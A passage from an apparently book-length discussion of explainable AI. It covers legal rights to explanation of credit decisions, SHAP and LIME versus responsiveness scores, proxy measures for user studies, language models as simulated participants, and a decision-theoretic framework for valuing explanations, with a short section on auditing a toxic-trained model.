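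Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal.

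In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable. The right in Article 86 formally applies already, because the Act applies from 2 August 2026 and the listed exceptions do not include that article. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in question, which include credit scoring. The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

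Every system in use today belongs to that older group, so Article 86 appears to have little practical effect before December 2027. A private lender that never redesigns its scoring system might not be subject to it at all. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not redesigned.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) lists three purposes for giving these reasons: to reveal discrimination, to reveal wrong data, and to show people how to get a better result in future.

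| Rule | What it provides | Goal it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, information about the logic | An intelligible account of how the company used a person's data | Contesting a decision |
| GDPR, access to personal data | The data themselves | Finding and correcting a factual error |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Understanding a decision, as a basis for contesting it |
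| AI Act, Article 77 | Documents about an AI system, for bodies that enforce equality law | Detecting discrimination |
| US credit law | The principal reasons for a refusal | Contesting, changing the outcome and detecting discrimination |

The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the right to explanation in Article 86. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This standard is stricter than the article's wording, because a lender could accurately describe the main elements of a refusal and still leave the applicant with nothing to dispute.

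### Reasons that lead nowhere

Recourse is the ability to get a different outcome by changing something about oneself. Many American lenders write their refusal letters by ranking features with SHAP or LIME and listing the highest-ranked ones. Cheon and colleagues point out that these methods don't account for whether people can change those features, and call the result "reasons without recourse".

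They propose a different number for each feature:

responsiveness score = changes to that feature that would reverse the decision / all changes to it that the person could make

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen change to one feature would work. It takes into account that some features can't change or can move in only one direction, and that changing one may alter another. For example, an applicant who builds up two more years of account history will also be two years older.

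Here are both numbers for the fictional applicant with 7 points, who needs 5 or fewer. The calculation allows debt to be anything from zero to ten tenths of income, and doesn't account for late payments eventually dropping out of the two-year record.

| Feature | SHAP attribution | Changes she could make | Changes that reverse the refusal | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +4.5 | None | None | 0 |
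| Tenths of income on debt | +1 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Years in current job | +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A letter based on SHAP would list late payments first, although the applicant can't undo them. Debt and job tenure, which she could change to get the loan, would rank far lower. The responsiveness scores also depend on which changes are counted. If only reductions in debt were counted, three of her four options would get her the loan, and the score for debt would be 0.75.

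Another applicant has four late payments, spends half her income on debt and has been in her job for five years, which gives 12 + 5 − 5 = 12 points. Debt has an attribution of +2, so the letter would probably mention it. But if she paid off all her debt, her total would still be 7. She already has the maximum credit for job tenure, so nothing she could change would get her the loan.

Cheon and colleagues counted such cases in three public sets of lending data. They trained several kinds of model on each set and wrote explanations with up to four features, the number the American consumer finance regulator recommends. These are the results for refused applicants under logistic regression:

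| | Home equity loans | German credit | Give Me Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could reverse the refusal by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Would have to change several | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Could not reverse it at all | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| LIME listed at least one feature that would work | 7.3% | 8.3% | 34.5% |
| SHAP listed at least one feature that would work | 22.7% | 0.0% | 53.2% |

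For home equity loans, 77.3% of SHAP's lists contained no feature that would work on its own. Most of these lists could not have included one, because 59% of refused applicants had no such feature. SHAP listed at least one for just over half of the other 41%. On the German data, three quarters of refused applicants had a feature that would have worked, but SHAP's lists never included one.

Leaving out features that nobody can change raised SHAP's figures to 29.7%, 34.9% and 66.9%. Most of the resulting lists still included at least one feature that would not work. Lists built from responsiveness scores contained only features that would work, but that follows from how the researchers chose the features. People who could not reverse the refusal with a single change got no list. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning those who need to change several things at once, and telling developers or regulators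 about those who have no way to change the result.

Knowing which feature to change may not be enough to get approved, because the letters usually don't say how far to change it or in which direction. In a more detailed version of the Give Me Credit data, one applicant was using 99% of his available credit. The model would have approved him at 66%, but not at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and would have got the loan only if they had earned at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP or LIME included a feature that applicants could change in the direction most people would expect and be approved for any change beyond some threshold.

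All these figures come from running models on stored records. They show how often a list could have helped, but because nobody received a letter or acted on one, the study couldn't measure how often people would have succeeded with it.

A list that is useless for recourse may still help someone contest a decision. Late payments account for most of the fictional applicant's score, so she should check them first if she suspects a mistake. SHAP would point her to the two payments that the bank's computers got wrong. But the responsiveness score for late payments is 0, so a letter designed to help her reapply would leave them out.

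### Feeling fairly treated and catching unfair treatment

Many studies of fairness ask people how fair a decision seems. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people how just they found automated decisions in several scenarios, explained in different styles, in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage*. The style affected people's judgments mainly when the same person saw more than one. A lender usually sends everyone the same kind of letter, so its applicants would have no other style to compare it with.

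These answers matter if the aim is to treat people with respect, and people who feel wronged are more likely to complain. But people can feel well treated by a model that discriminates against them, especially if the reasons given for its decisions sound sensible, and they can object to a model that treats every group alike.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) measured people's decisions as well as their feelings. Participants guessed a person's occupation from a short biography. They saw an AI system's recommendation and, in some conditions, highlights on the words it was based on. A recommendation could be wrong in a way that matched a gender stereotype, and a fair-minded reviewer would want to override it.

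The highlights changed how fair people thought the system was, and those who thought it less fair overrode it more often. But the highlights did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. People overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were irrelevant to the job and obviously linked to gender. They also accepted more of the wrong recommendations that fitted those stereotypes when the words looked relevant to the job.

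Explanations can make outcomes fairer without helping anyone recognise an unfair decision. When an explanation shows a gendered word, people become suspicious and override good and bad recommendations alike. If the system has been favouring one group, some of those overrides will narrow the gap between groups by luck. People would be less suspicious of a system that discriminated through words that seem unrelated to gender.

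The regulator worries that the loan score's use of "years in current job", which seems reasonable, could penalize women who have taken time off to raise children. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected feature directly with models that used another feature as a proxy for it. Explanations helped people detect the direct bias but not the indirect bias, and in both cases they tended to make people agree more with the biased outputs. When the bias was indirect, it helped to tell people about the bias or about the correlation between the proxy and the protected feature.

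Warning a reviewer that job tenure is linked to sex requires measuring the link, and that requires knowing each applicant's sex. Privacy law has made such measurements difficult for ethnicity, health and other sensitive data. The Digital Omnibus now lets companies process this data for any AI system, under strict safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that it does not require companies to check for bias.

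### Counting reversals

To test whether an explanation helps reviewers detect discrimination, researchers can plant discrimination in a model, as they plant faults for developers to find. Suppose they secretly make the loan score add 2 points for every woman. A woman whose own record gives 4 or 5 points now gets 6 or 7, and the model refuses her because of her sex. It would have refused a woman with 9 points even without the extra 2.

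Reviewers then see a mixture of refusals, with or without the explanation, and decide which ones to reverse. These invented results are for 100 refusals:

| | Discriminatory refusals reversed, out of 20 | Other refusals reversed, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 5 (25%) | 8 (10%) |
| With explanation | 12 (60%) | 36 (45%) |

The explanation made reviewers more willing to reverse decisions in general, much as gendered words did in the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues. The gap between the two columns is 15 percentage points in both rows. A researcher who counted only the first column would miss this and report that the explanation more than doubled the number of discriminatory refusals that reviewers caught. A good explanation would raise the first figure without changing the second. The researchers should then repeat the test with a proxy in place of the 2 secret points,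 since an explanation that reveals one may hide the other.

A reviewer who reads one application at a time may be unable to detect a proxy, however good the explanation. A regulator who suspects that using job tenure penalizes women would learn more by comparing refusal rates for men and women with similar repayment records. The test should therefore give some reviewers those rates instead of an explanation.

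To test recourse, the researchers would randomly give refused applicants either an explanation or a plain refusal, let them act on it, and run their new details through the model. They would then compare the share of each group that gets approved. In a laboratory, volunteers could play the applicants, with limited time and money to make changes. Some volunteers should have records that no change would get approved, because a good explanation would stop them from wasting their effort.

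In a real trial, the changes might take a year, and the lender might replace the model in the meantime, so the researchers should run the applicants' new details through both the old and new models. They should also check whether the newly approved borrowers repay. Otherwise they might count an explanation as successful when it taught people to improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits, as in Lipton's example.

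To find out whether people can contest a decision, the researchers would need another version of the test, in which some records contain errors and others are correct. They would count how many applicants with an error in their record find it, and how many with a correct record dispute it anyway. They would also have to track the outcome of each valid challenge, because the officer who handles it might check only the addition, which was already correct. If she instead deletes the two false late payments, the applicant's total falls from 7 to 1.

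## Can an easier measurement stand in for the real test?

A lender that wants to know whether its refusal letters help people may have to wait a year while applicants change their finances and reapply. It could instead ask them the same week whether the letter was helpful, or have a program count the reasons in each letter. A proxy measure is an easier measurement like these, used in place of the outcome someone cares about. A proxy saves time and money, but it is only useful if it leads the lender to choose the same letter as the year-long test would.

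### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of interpretability into three levels.

| Level | Who does what | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Loan officers decide on applications |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, do a simplified task | Volunteers predict the score's output |
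| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part; a formula gives the result | A program counts the features in the score |

The top level gives the strongest evidence, but it takes the most time and needs people who are hard to recruit. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow experts to do a shortened version of the task. They also recommend measuring how much explanations written by people help with the same task, as a baseline for the model's explanations.

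Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formal measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being measured. If volunteers have shown that they can use short scoring systems, a researcher can reasonably report that a new one is just as short and more accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept formal measures when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Those are good reasons to postpone the real test, but they don't make a formal measure better at predicting its result.

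A lower level can therefore replace a higher one only after somebody has shown that it predicts the higher one's results. It need not predict the exact figures, because a designer who is choosing between two displays only needs to know which is better. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition that guarantees the right order. If a proxy's error is its score minus the score on the real test, the order is right whenever:

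|error for A − error for B| < |real score of A − real score of B|

Suppose loan officers catch 60% of wrong outputs with display A and 45% with display B, and a proxy gives 85% and 75%. The proxy is too high by 25 points for A and 30 for B. These errors differ by 5 points, less than the real gap of 15, so the better display, A, still scores higher on the proxy. If officers had caught 57% with display B, the same errors would give 85% and 87%, and B would score higher even though A is better. A proxy is therefore most useful when the real difference is large.

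Measuring a proxy's errors requires running the real test on at least some displays. The proxy then saves work only on new displays, and only if they are similar to the ones already tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting results for many methods on many real tasks to learn which proxies suit which tasks, but acknowledged that this would be expensive because each result needs its own experiment.

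### The designer's intuition

Designers often assume that people will understand a display. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that a third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers without a human test treated their method as "intuitively obvious", for instance because its explanations were concise or in ordinary language. It also cites evidence that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand methods they helped design.

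Even a correct explanation can mislead people in ways its designers did not expect. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked people whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise the price a model gave it. In a pilot, the instructions said that a positive importance score meant a measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants took this to mean that a longer item would cost more, but a positive score doesn't imply that. For example, the fictional loan applicant's three years in her job have a SHAP attribution of +1, but a fourth year would lower her total. The researchers shortened the definition and let people learn from feedback instead.

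Intuition is useful for coming up with displays and for rejecting a screen with a thousand weights on it, but it is a poor way to choose between two sensible displays. The researchers in the apartment experiments had expected visible weights to help people correct the model's mistakes.

### Ratings and simplified tasks

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) directly compared proxies with a decision task. They showed people 24 pictures of meals, along with a simulated AI system's judgments of whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The system was right 75% of the time. For half the meals it showed four similar meals as examples, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

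In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the system would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the system's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, and the rest either saw recommendations alone or worked without an AI system.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
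| Proxy task: average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Decision task: correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision task: average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |

A researcher who ran only the proxy task would have found no difference in performance. In the decision task, people were significantly more likely to reject a wrong recommendation when they saw examples (p = 0.01). The group averages give a d′ of about 1.1 with examples and 0.8 with ingredient lists, so examples seem to have helped people tell wrong recommendations from right ones. This difference wasn't visible in total scores either, because the system was usually right and people gave similar numbers of correct answers overall with both displays.

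Ratings were no better a guide. People in the decision task trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though they were worse at catching errors with the lists than with the examples. People in the proxy task preferred the examples, so a designer who followed their ratings would have chosen the better display for catching errors, but only because the preference happened to reverse between tasks.

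Buçinca and colleagues think that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while people making decisions can skip them. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as people did in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. If so, the common method of studying displays by having people think aloud also changes how people use them. But most of the 11 were graduate students, so they may have preferred the examples anyway.

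The main experiments also differed in pay and in whether people knew the true fat content. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and found the same main results.

Other studies have found similar problems with ratings. Students in Hase and Bansal's study rated some explanations highly but did not clearly predict the model better with them, and greater confidence in the apartment model did not make people follow it more closely. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when a misleading explanation hid its bias as when a truthful one revealed it. Choosing the explanation that produced more trust would therefore have meant choosing the misleading one.

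Ratings can still show whether people find a screen confusing or dislike it enough to stop using it. If the goal is for applicants to feel respected, a rating may be the most direct measure. Similarly, predicting the model's output is the real task for the health worker with a printed card. For other goals, a simulation test shows whether people can understand a display when they have to study it. A poor result is a warning, but it doesn't rule out every benefit. For example, a link from each late payment to the bank's records could help an officer catch an error without helping her predict the score.

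### Faithfulness and sparsity

Researchers can test an explanation's faithfulness without recruiting participants. One test is to change a single input and compare the effect on the output with the importance the explanation gave that input. If the fictional applicant had the average 0.5 late payments instead of 2, her total would fall from 7 to 2.5. The drop of 4.5 matches her SHAP attribution. An explanation that ranked her job history above her late payments would fail this test.

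Another test scrambles the numbers a network has learned and generates the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. Nauta and colleagues stress that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change and still be wrong.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by judging whether it seems reasonable. A heatmap that highlights the snow behind a wolf looks like a bad explanation, but it may be accurate if the model is bad and relies on the snow. Nauta and colleagues also report the objection that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that reflect what the network does. Tests with people and tests of faithfulness therefore can't replace each other.

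An unfaithful explanation should be discarded if people will use it to draw conclusions about the model. It would lead a developer to look for the wrong fault, or an applicant to dispute the wrong entry in her record. Faithfulness matters less for material that helps people check an answer. For example, a sentence from an encyclopaedia can confirm where Einstein was born even if the model never used it, but a designer should then present it as evidence, not as the model's reason.

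An explanation that passes a faithfulness test is worth testing with people, but it may not help them. In the apartment experiments, the visible weights were perfectly faithful because they were the model itself, yet people who saw them were worse at correcting the model's big mistakes.

Sparsity measures how little an explanation contains, usually by counting features, rules or words. It can rule out a model that is too big to read. But in the experiments with rules about aliens, new concepts slowed people down much more than extra rules did, so simply counting everything in an explanation would be a poor way to predict even how fast people can use it.

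A sparse explanation can be useless to applicants. Researchers often look for the counterfactual explanation that changes the fewest features. Telling the fictional applicant that she needed one fewer late payment does as well as possible on that measure because it changes only one feature, but she can't undo a late payment.

### Training an algorithm to play the user

Both of these formal measures ignore what people want to do with the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest a formal test for each task, in three steps:

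1. They collect many cases with the information a user would see, including the explanation, and the right answer to the user's question.
2. They train a program on some of these cases, much as an experimenter lets people practise.
3. They measure how often the program answers correctly on new cases.

If the program does much better with one explanation than with another, the first contains more usable information for the task. The researchers compared the program with people on two questions. One was the question about furniture, and the other was about one of the faults Kaur and colleagues had planted, in which missing ages were filled in with the average. For each question, they assigned 20 people from Mechanical Turk to each display.

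| Display | Furniture: program | Furniture: people | Filled-in ages: program | Filled-in ages: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalized additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For each question, the program identified the displays that helped people. LIME was the best on the furniture question but did not clearly help people find the filled-in ages, while SHAP did the reverse. A single score for LIME's quality could not have predicted both results.

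The program was much more accurate than people, and Chen and colleagues warn against using its accuracy to predict how well people will do. They also advise ignoring small differences between displays. The program doesn't get tired, anchor on a number or get persuaded by an argument, so it could not have revealed the harm that visible weights did in the apartment experiments.

A low score for the program is a reason to drop an explanation, but the researcher has to make sure that the low score isn't caused by the program. When Chen and colleagues tried another kind of program on the furniture question, it scored 48% with LIME after 16 training cases and 99.6% after 64. People also have knowledge that a program lacks.

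They report a third match with earlier findings, this time Hase and Bansal's results for income records, where both the program and people did best with LIME. This match is weaker evidence because the program saw an explanation for every test case, which Hase and Bansal avoided in their forward test.

### Language models as participants

A language model needs no training for each task and can read the same instructions as a person. Kenny and colleagues gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For four of the studies, they checked whether the models put the displays in the same order as people had. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

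| Task in the original study | What they compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict blood alcohol levels | 3 displays | 0.71 |
| Predicting income with AI advice | 3 displays | 0.67 |
| Improving a model by changing its training data | 3 displays | 0.57 |
| Deciding whether to see a recommended film | 6 displays | 0.76 |
| Deciding whether to follow advice after a loan refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

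These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because three displays have only six possible orders and half of those give a correlation of at least 0.5. A model that answered at random would have a 50% chance of a positive correlation. On each of the three-display tasks, 12 to 14 of the 14 models had a positive correlation, which is more than chance would suggest, although similar models may make the same mistakes. On the task of improving a model, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of −0.5.

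The last row of the table covers willingness to follow a plan, which the language models rated lower when the plan required bigger changes. People in the original study had shown the same tendency, but Kenny and colleagues did not have that study's materials and used different loan data, so they could not compare ratings plan by plan.

For AI advice, the researchers compared overall accuracy. Ana and Ben score the same on that measure, so equal accuracy for models and people would not show that the models reject wrong advice as often as people do. The researchers also tried a second task, based on short biographies, but left it out of the main analysis because the models did so well without advice that the displays could improve their accuracy only slightly.

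A larger sample doesn't solve these problems. With 100 answers for each display, about 93% of the models' comparisons matched those from the full data. A model's ranking therefore stabilizes quickly, but it may still differ from people's ranking.

Hong and Roth found that GPT-4's explanations improved language models' predictions far more than people's. This is another reason for caution, because a designer who tested the explanations on models instead of people would have badly overestimated how much they help people.

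Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to compare very different kinds of explanation, then testing the most promising ones on people. They do not expect the models to replace user testing. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test concept-based explanations, also treats the models as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

### How often do researchers test people?

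Suh and colleagues searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had phrases in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested their method on people.

The true share is probably higher. The search counted a paper only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the search missed papers that mentioned a "user study" and used none of the other phrases. It also missed papers that described their experiment only in the main text. It would have missed the paper on the experiment with pictures of meals, because the abstract contains "two online experiments" but none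 of the required phrases.

Suh and colleagues calculated the 0.7% figure as if none of the 18,001 unread papers had tested people. They argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten of the papers that tested people, the share would still be only 7%.

Nauta and colleagues classified 312 papers individually and found that 22% included a user study, with little change from year to year. The papers came from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, so the share may be different elsewhere or in later work. Only 23% of the papers with a user study tested domain experts, or about 5% of all the papers.

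Some of these tests also show little about whether an explanation works. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as including tests with people, 13 did not report how many took part. Many of the 128 asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred its explanation to an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

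## How is a test for one stated goal designed?

A study with hundreds of participants can still show little if its designers never worked out what a good decision would be or how much people's decisions could improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory, the study of choices under uncertainty, to work out both before anyone sees an explanation. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on one stated task.

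### How much could decisions improve?

They describe a task by four things:

- the actions a person can choose from
- the possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown when the person decides
- the utility, which is a score for each action in each state
- the information the person sees, and how often it goes with each state

The main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't. Skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease, because nobody finds out. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of disease is above 50%.

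Suppose a quarter of patients have a 90% risk and the rest have a 10% risk. A doctor who can't tell the two groups apart has to treat everybody alike. The overall risk is 30%, so she would average 0.30 by doing a biopsy on everyone and 0.50 by doing none. Her best score without case information, R_∅, is 0.50. A doctor who can tell the groups apart does biopsies only on the high-risk patients:

R_X = 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60

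Here X is the information about each case. Nobody who has only that information can average more than R_X, so the largest possible improvement is R_X − R_∅, which is 0.10. If an explanation raises doctors' average score by 0.02, that gain is a fifth of the possible improvement.

The room for improvement depends on the utility as well as the information. If avoiding a biopsy were worth 0.95, even a 90% risk would not justify one. The best policy would be no biopsies, with or without case information, so the room for improvement would be zero. No explanation of a patient's risk could improve on that policy, and a designer can calculate this before recruiting anyone. Where people disagree about the utility, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of utilities and taking the worst case.

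Doctors may also achieve part of the possible improvement without any explanation. For example, if they order biopsies for 60% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk ones, their average is 0.53.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement | 0.60 − 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Part that doctors do not already capture | 0.60 − 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Measured effect of showing the explanation | 0.55 − 0.53 | 0.02 |

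For the second row, Guo and colleagues subtract the best score that an ideal reasoner could get from seeing only the doctors' decisions. Here that equals the doctors' own score, but it can be higher. Doctors who did biopsies on exactly the wrong patients would average 0.20, while an ideal reasoner who saw their decisions would do the opposite and average 0.60. Such doctors can already tell the two groups apart, but need help using what they know.

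A measured effect can even exceed the room for improvement. Doctors who biopsy every patient average 0.30. If an explanation frightened them into doing no biopsies, their average would rise by 0.20, twice the room for improvement, although they would be no better at telling patients apart. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of poor task design, since telling the doctors the average risk could have had the same effect.

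### Estimating the room from real records

Guo and colleagues also applied the setup of the biopsy example to hospital records, with heart problems as the disease and chest X-rays as part of the information. The room for improvement was about 0.12, a quarter of the score without case information. They then calculated how well an ideal reasoner could score with only an explanation and no X-ray. Similar past cases improved the score more than LIME or SHAP, but each of the three provided less than half of the possible improvement. The study involved no doctors and simulated their decisions by applying a simple rule to radiology reports.

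R_X is hard to estimate for X-rays because no two are identical. A reasoner who had memorized the records could match every X-ray to its outcome and appear perfect. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases, estimate the risk in each group from one part of the records, and test the estimates on the rest. The result depends on how well the grouping preserves the differences that matter.

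A doctor may also know things the records leave out, such as how ill the patient looks, and so could beat R_X. To check for this, the researchers give the ideal reasoner the doctors' decisions along with the records. If its score goes up, the doctors know something that isn't in the records, and the higher score becomes the limit.

### Why would an explanation help anyone?

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one set of information from another without knowing the true state, the original set is worth at least as much for every possible utility. The argument then has three steps:

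1. Anyone with the inputs and the output can calculate the explanation, so having the first two is at least as good as having all three.
2. Anyone with all three can ignore the explanation, so having all three is at least as good as having the first two.
3. The two sets of information are therefore worth exactly the same.

By similar reasoning, the model's output does not help an ideal reasoner who sees all the model's inputs. An ideal loan officer would already know how often applicants repay for every combination of late payments, debt and years in the job. She would learn nothing new from the total of 7 or from the attribution of +4.5 for late payments.

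Real officers don't have this knowledge, and couldn't apply it perfectly if they did. Explanations of this kind can help them only by making up for a human limitation, so a designer should be able to name the limitation. Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of people:

- Some take in only a blurred version of the case, like a doctor who skims an X-ray. An explanation helps them if it is easier to use than the X-ray.
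- Others know the odds but don't reliably choose the best action, perhaps because they are short of time. An explanation can help them judge whether to go along with the model.
- Some have no idea how the inputs or the model's outputs relate to the disease. They have no basis for judging an explanation, so it must tell them something direct, such as the chance that the model is right.

The proof covers only explanations that a program computes from the inputs and the output. If the officer's screen links each late payment to the bank's record of its computer failures, the link adds information that the model never had, which could help even an ideal officer.

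Guo and colleagues also use the framework to reject Fok and Weld's view that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They object that this view counts only what an explanation reveals directly about the true state, and ignores how the explanation relates to the case and the model's output. For instance, a heatmap that highlights the corner of an X-ray can't show whether the patient is ill, but a doctor who knows that the model is often wrong when it relies on that corner might lower her estimate of the risk from 60% to 40% and decide against a biopsy.

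The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Fok and Weld wanted to explain when a person and a model together do better than either alone, and an explanation can improve some decisions without achieving that. Their maze example also fits the framework of Guo and colleagues, because the highlighted path helps a real person but would not help an ideal reasoner. The two accounts still lead to different advice for designers about explanations that people can't check. Fok and Weld would expect little from them, while Guo and colleagues would measure whether they contain information that people aren't already using.

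### Two experiments with opposite results

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two published experiments. In one, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Mechanical Turk workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Eighty participants saw each display, and each participant judged 20 reviews. The model was right 87% of the time.

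| What people saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues estimate that heatmaps produced a gain of 10 percentage points over showing the answer alone (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and that similar reviews produced a gain of 8 points (4 to 11). But heatmaps that highlighted ten words at random also produced a gain of 7 points (3 to 10).

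Random highlights don't show what the model relied on, but they made people follow it more often. Following the model was a good strategy because it was right much more often than they were. People agreed with it in 73.4% of cases with random heatmaps and 78.7% with real ones, so the real ones had some extra influence. However, the averages Lai and Tan report for real heatmaps imply that people followed about 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones, so they could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

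Other uninformative additions also led people to follow the model more. Telling them that it was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, had this effect compared with telling them nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant 5 right answers out of 10 removed most of the effect.

In the second experiment, people had less to gain from copying the model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues had noticed that in earlier studies the model alone usually did better than people working with it, so for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) they selected cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. The model correctly judged whether beer and book reviews were positive 84% of the time, and it correctly answered 65% of questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the other groups also saw an explanation. About 100 participants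 saw each display.

In all three tasks, people with the model did better than people or the model alone, but explanations made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure and 88% when they also saw highlighted reasons for the model's answer (p = 0.24). For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. For book reviews, people's accuracy instead rose by 5 points when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of those mistakes were easy to spot.

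Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of reviews and found average effects between −2 and +1 points. On beer reviews, highlighting reasons for both possible answers did slight harm (−2 points, with an interval of −3 to −1). They attribute the lack of improvement to overlap, since people's decisions without explanations already contained almost all the useful information in the explanations. In the hotel task, those decisions contained only about a fifth of the available information.

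They say that their calculation would have predicted the failure on beer and book reviews if someone had done it before the experiment. That is plausible, but they did it after the results were public. The random heatmaps also show a limit of the approach, which measures how much information an explanation could give people. An explanation that gives them almost none can still raise their scores by leading them to follow a good model.

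### An audit with a simulated judge

The same measures can show whether an investigation failed because the tool didn't provide evidence or because the investigator didn't use it. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. The judge saw a prompt and the text one of the models generated from it, and had to decide whether that model was toxic. In some versions of the test, the judge also saw one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, each with a short description of the kind of text that activates it.

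The judge was Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a human auditor. One or two features did not make it more accurate. Three raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and five by 4 points (interval 3 to 5). But three features contained nearly everything an ideal reasoner needed, leaving only about 4% of the possible improvement to be gained from the text. The judge used little of this evidence, much as the AI agent in AuditBench sometimes found a revealing feature but missed its meaning.

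The experiment gives little evidence of how well a person would do. Qwen3-14B also wrote the feature descriptions, which might be clearer or more confusing to human auditors than to the model. The judge also had instructions to look for toxicity, while a developer often doesn't know what kind of fault to expect.

### A fraud experiment, done twice

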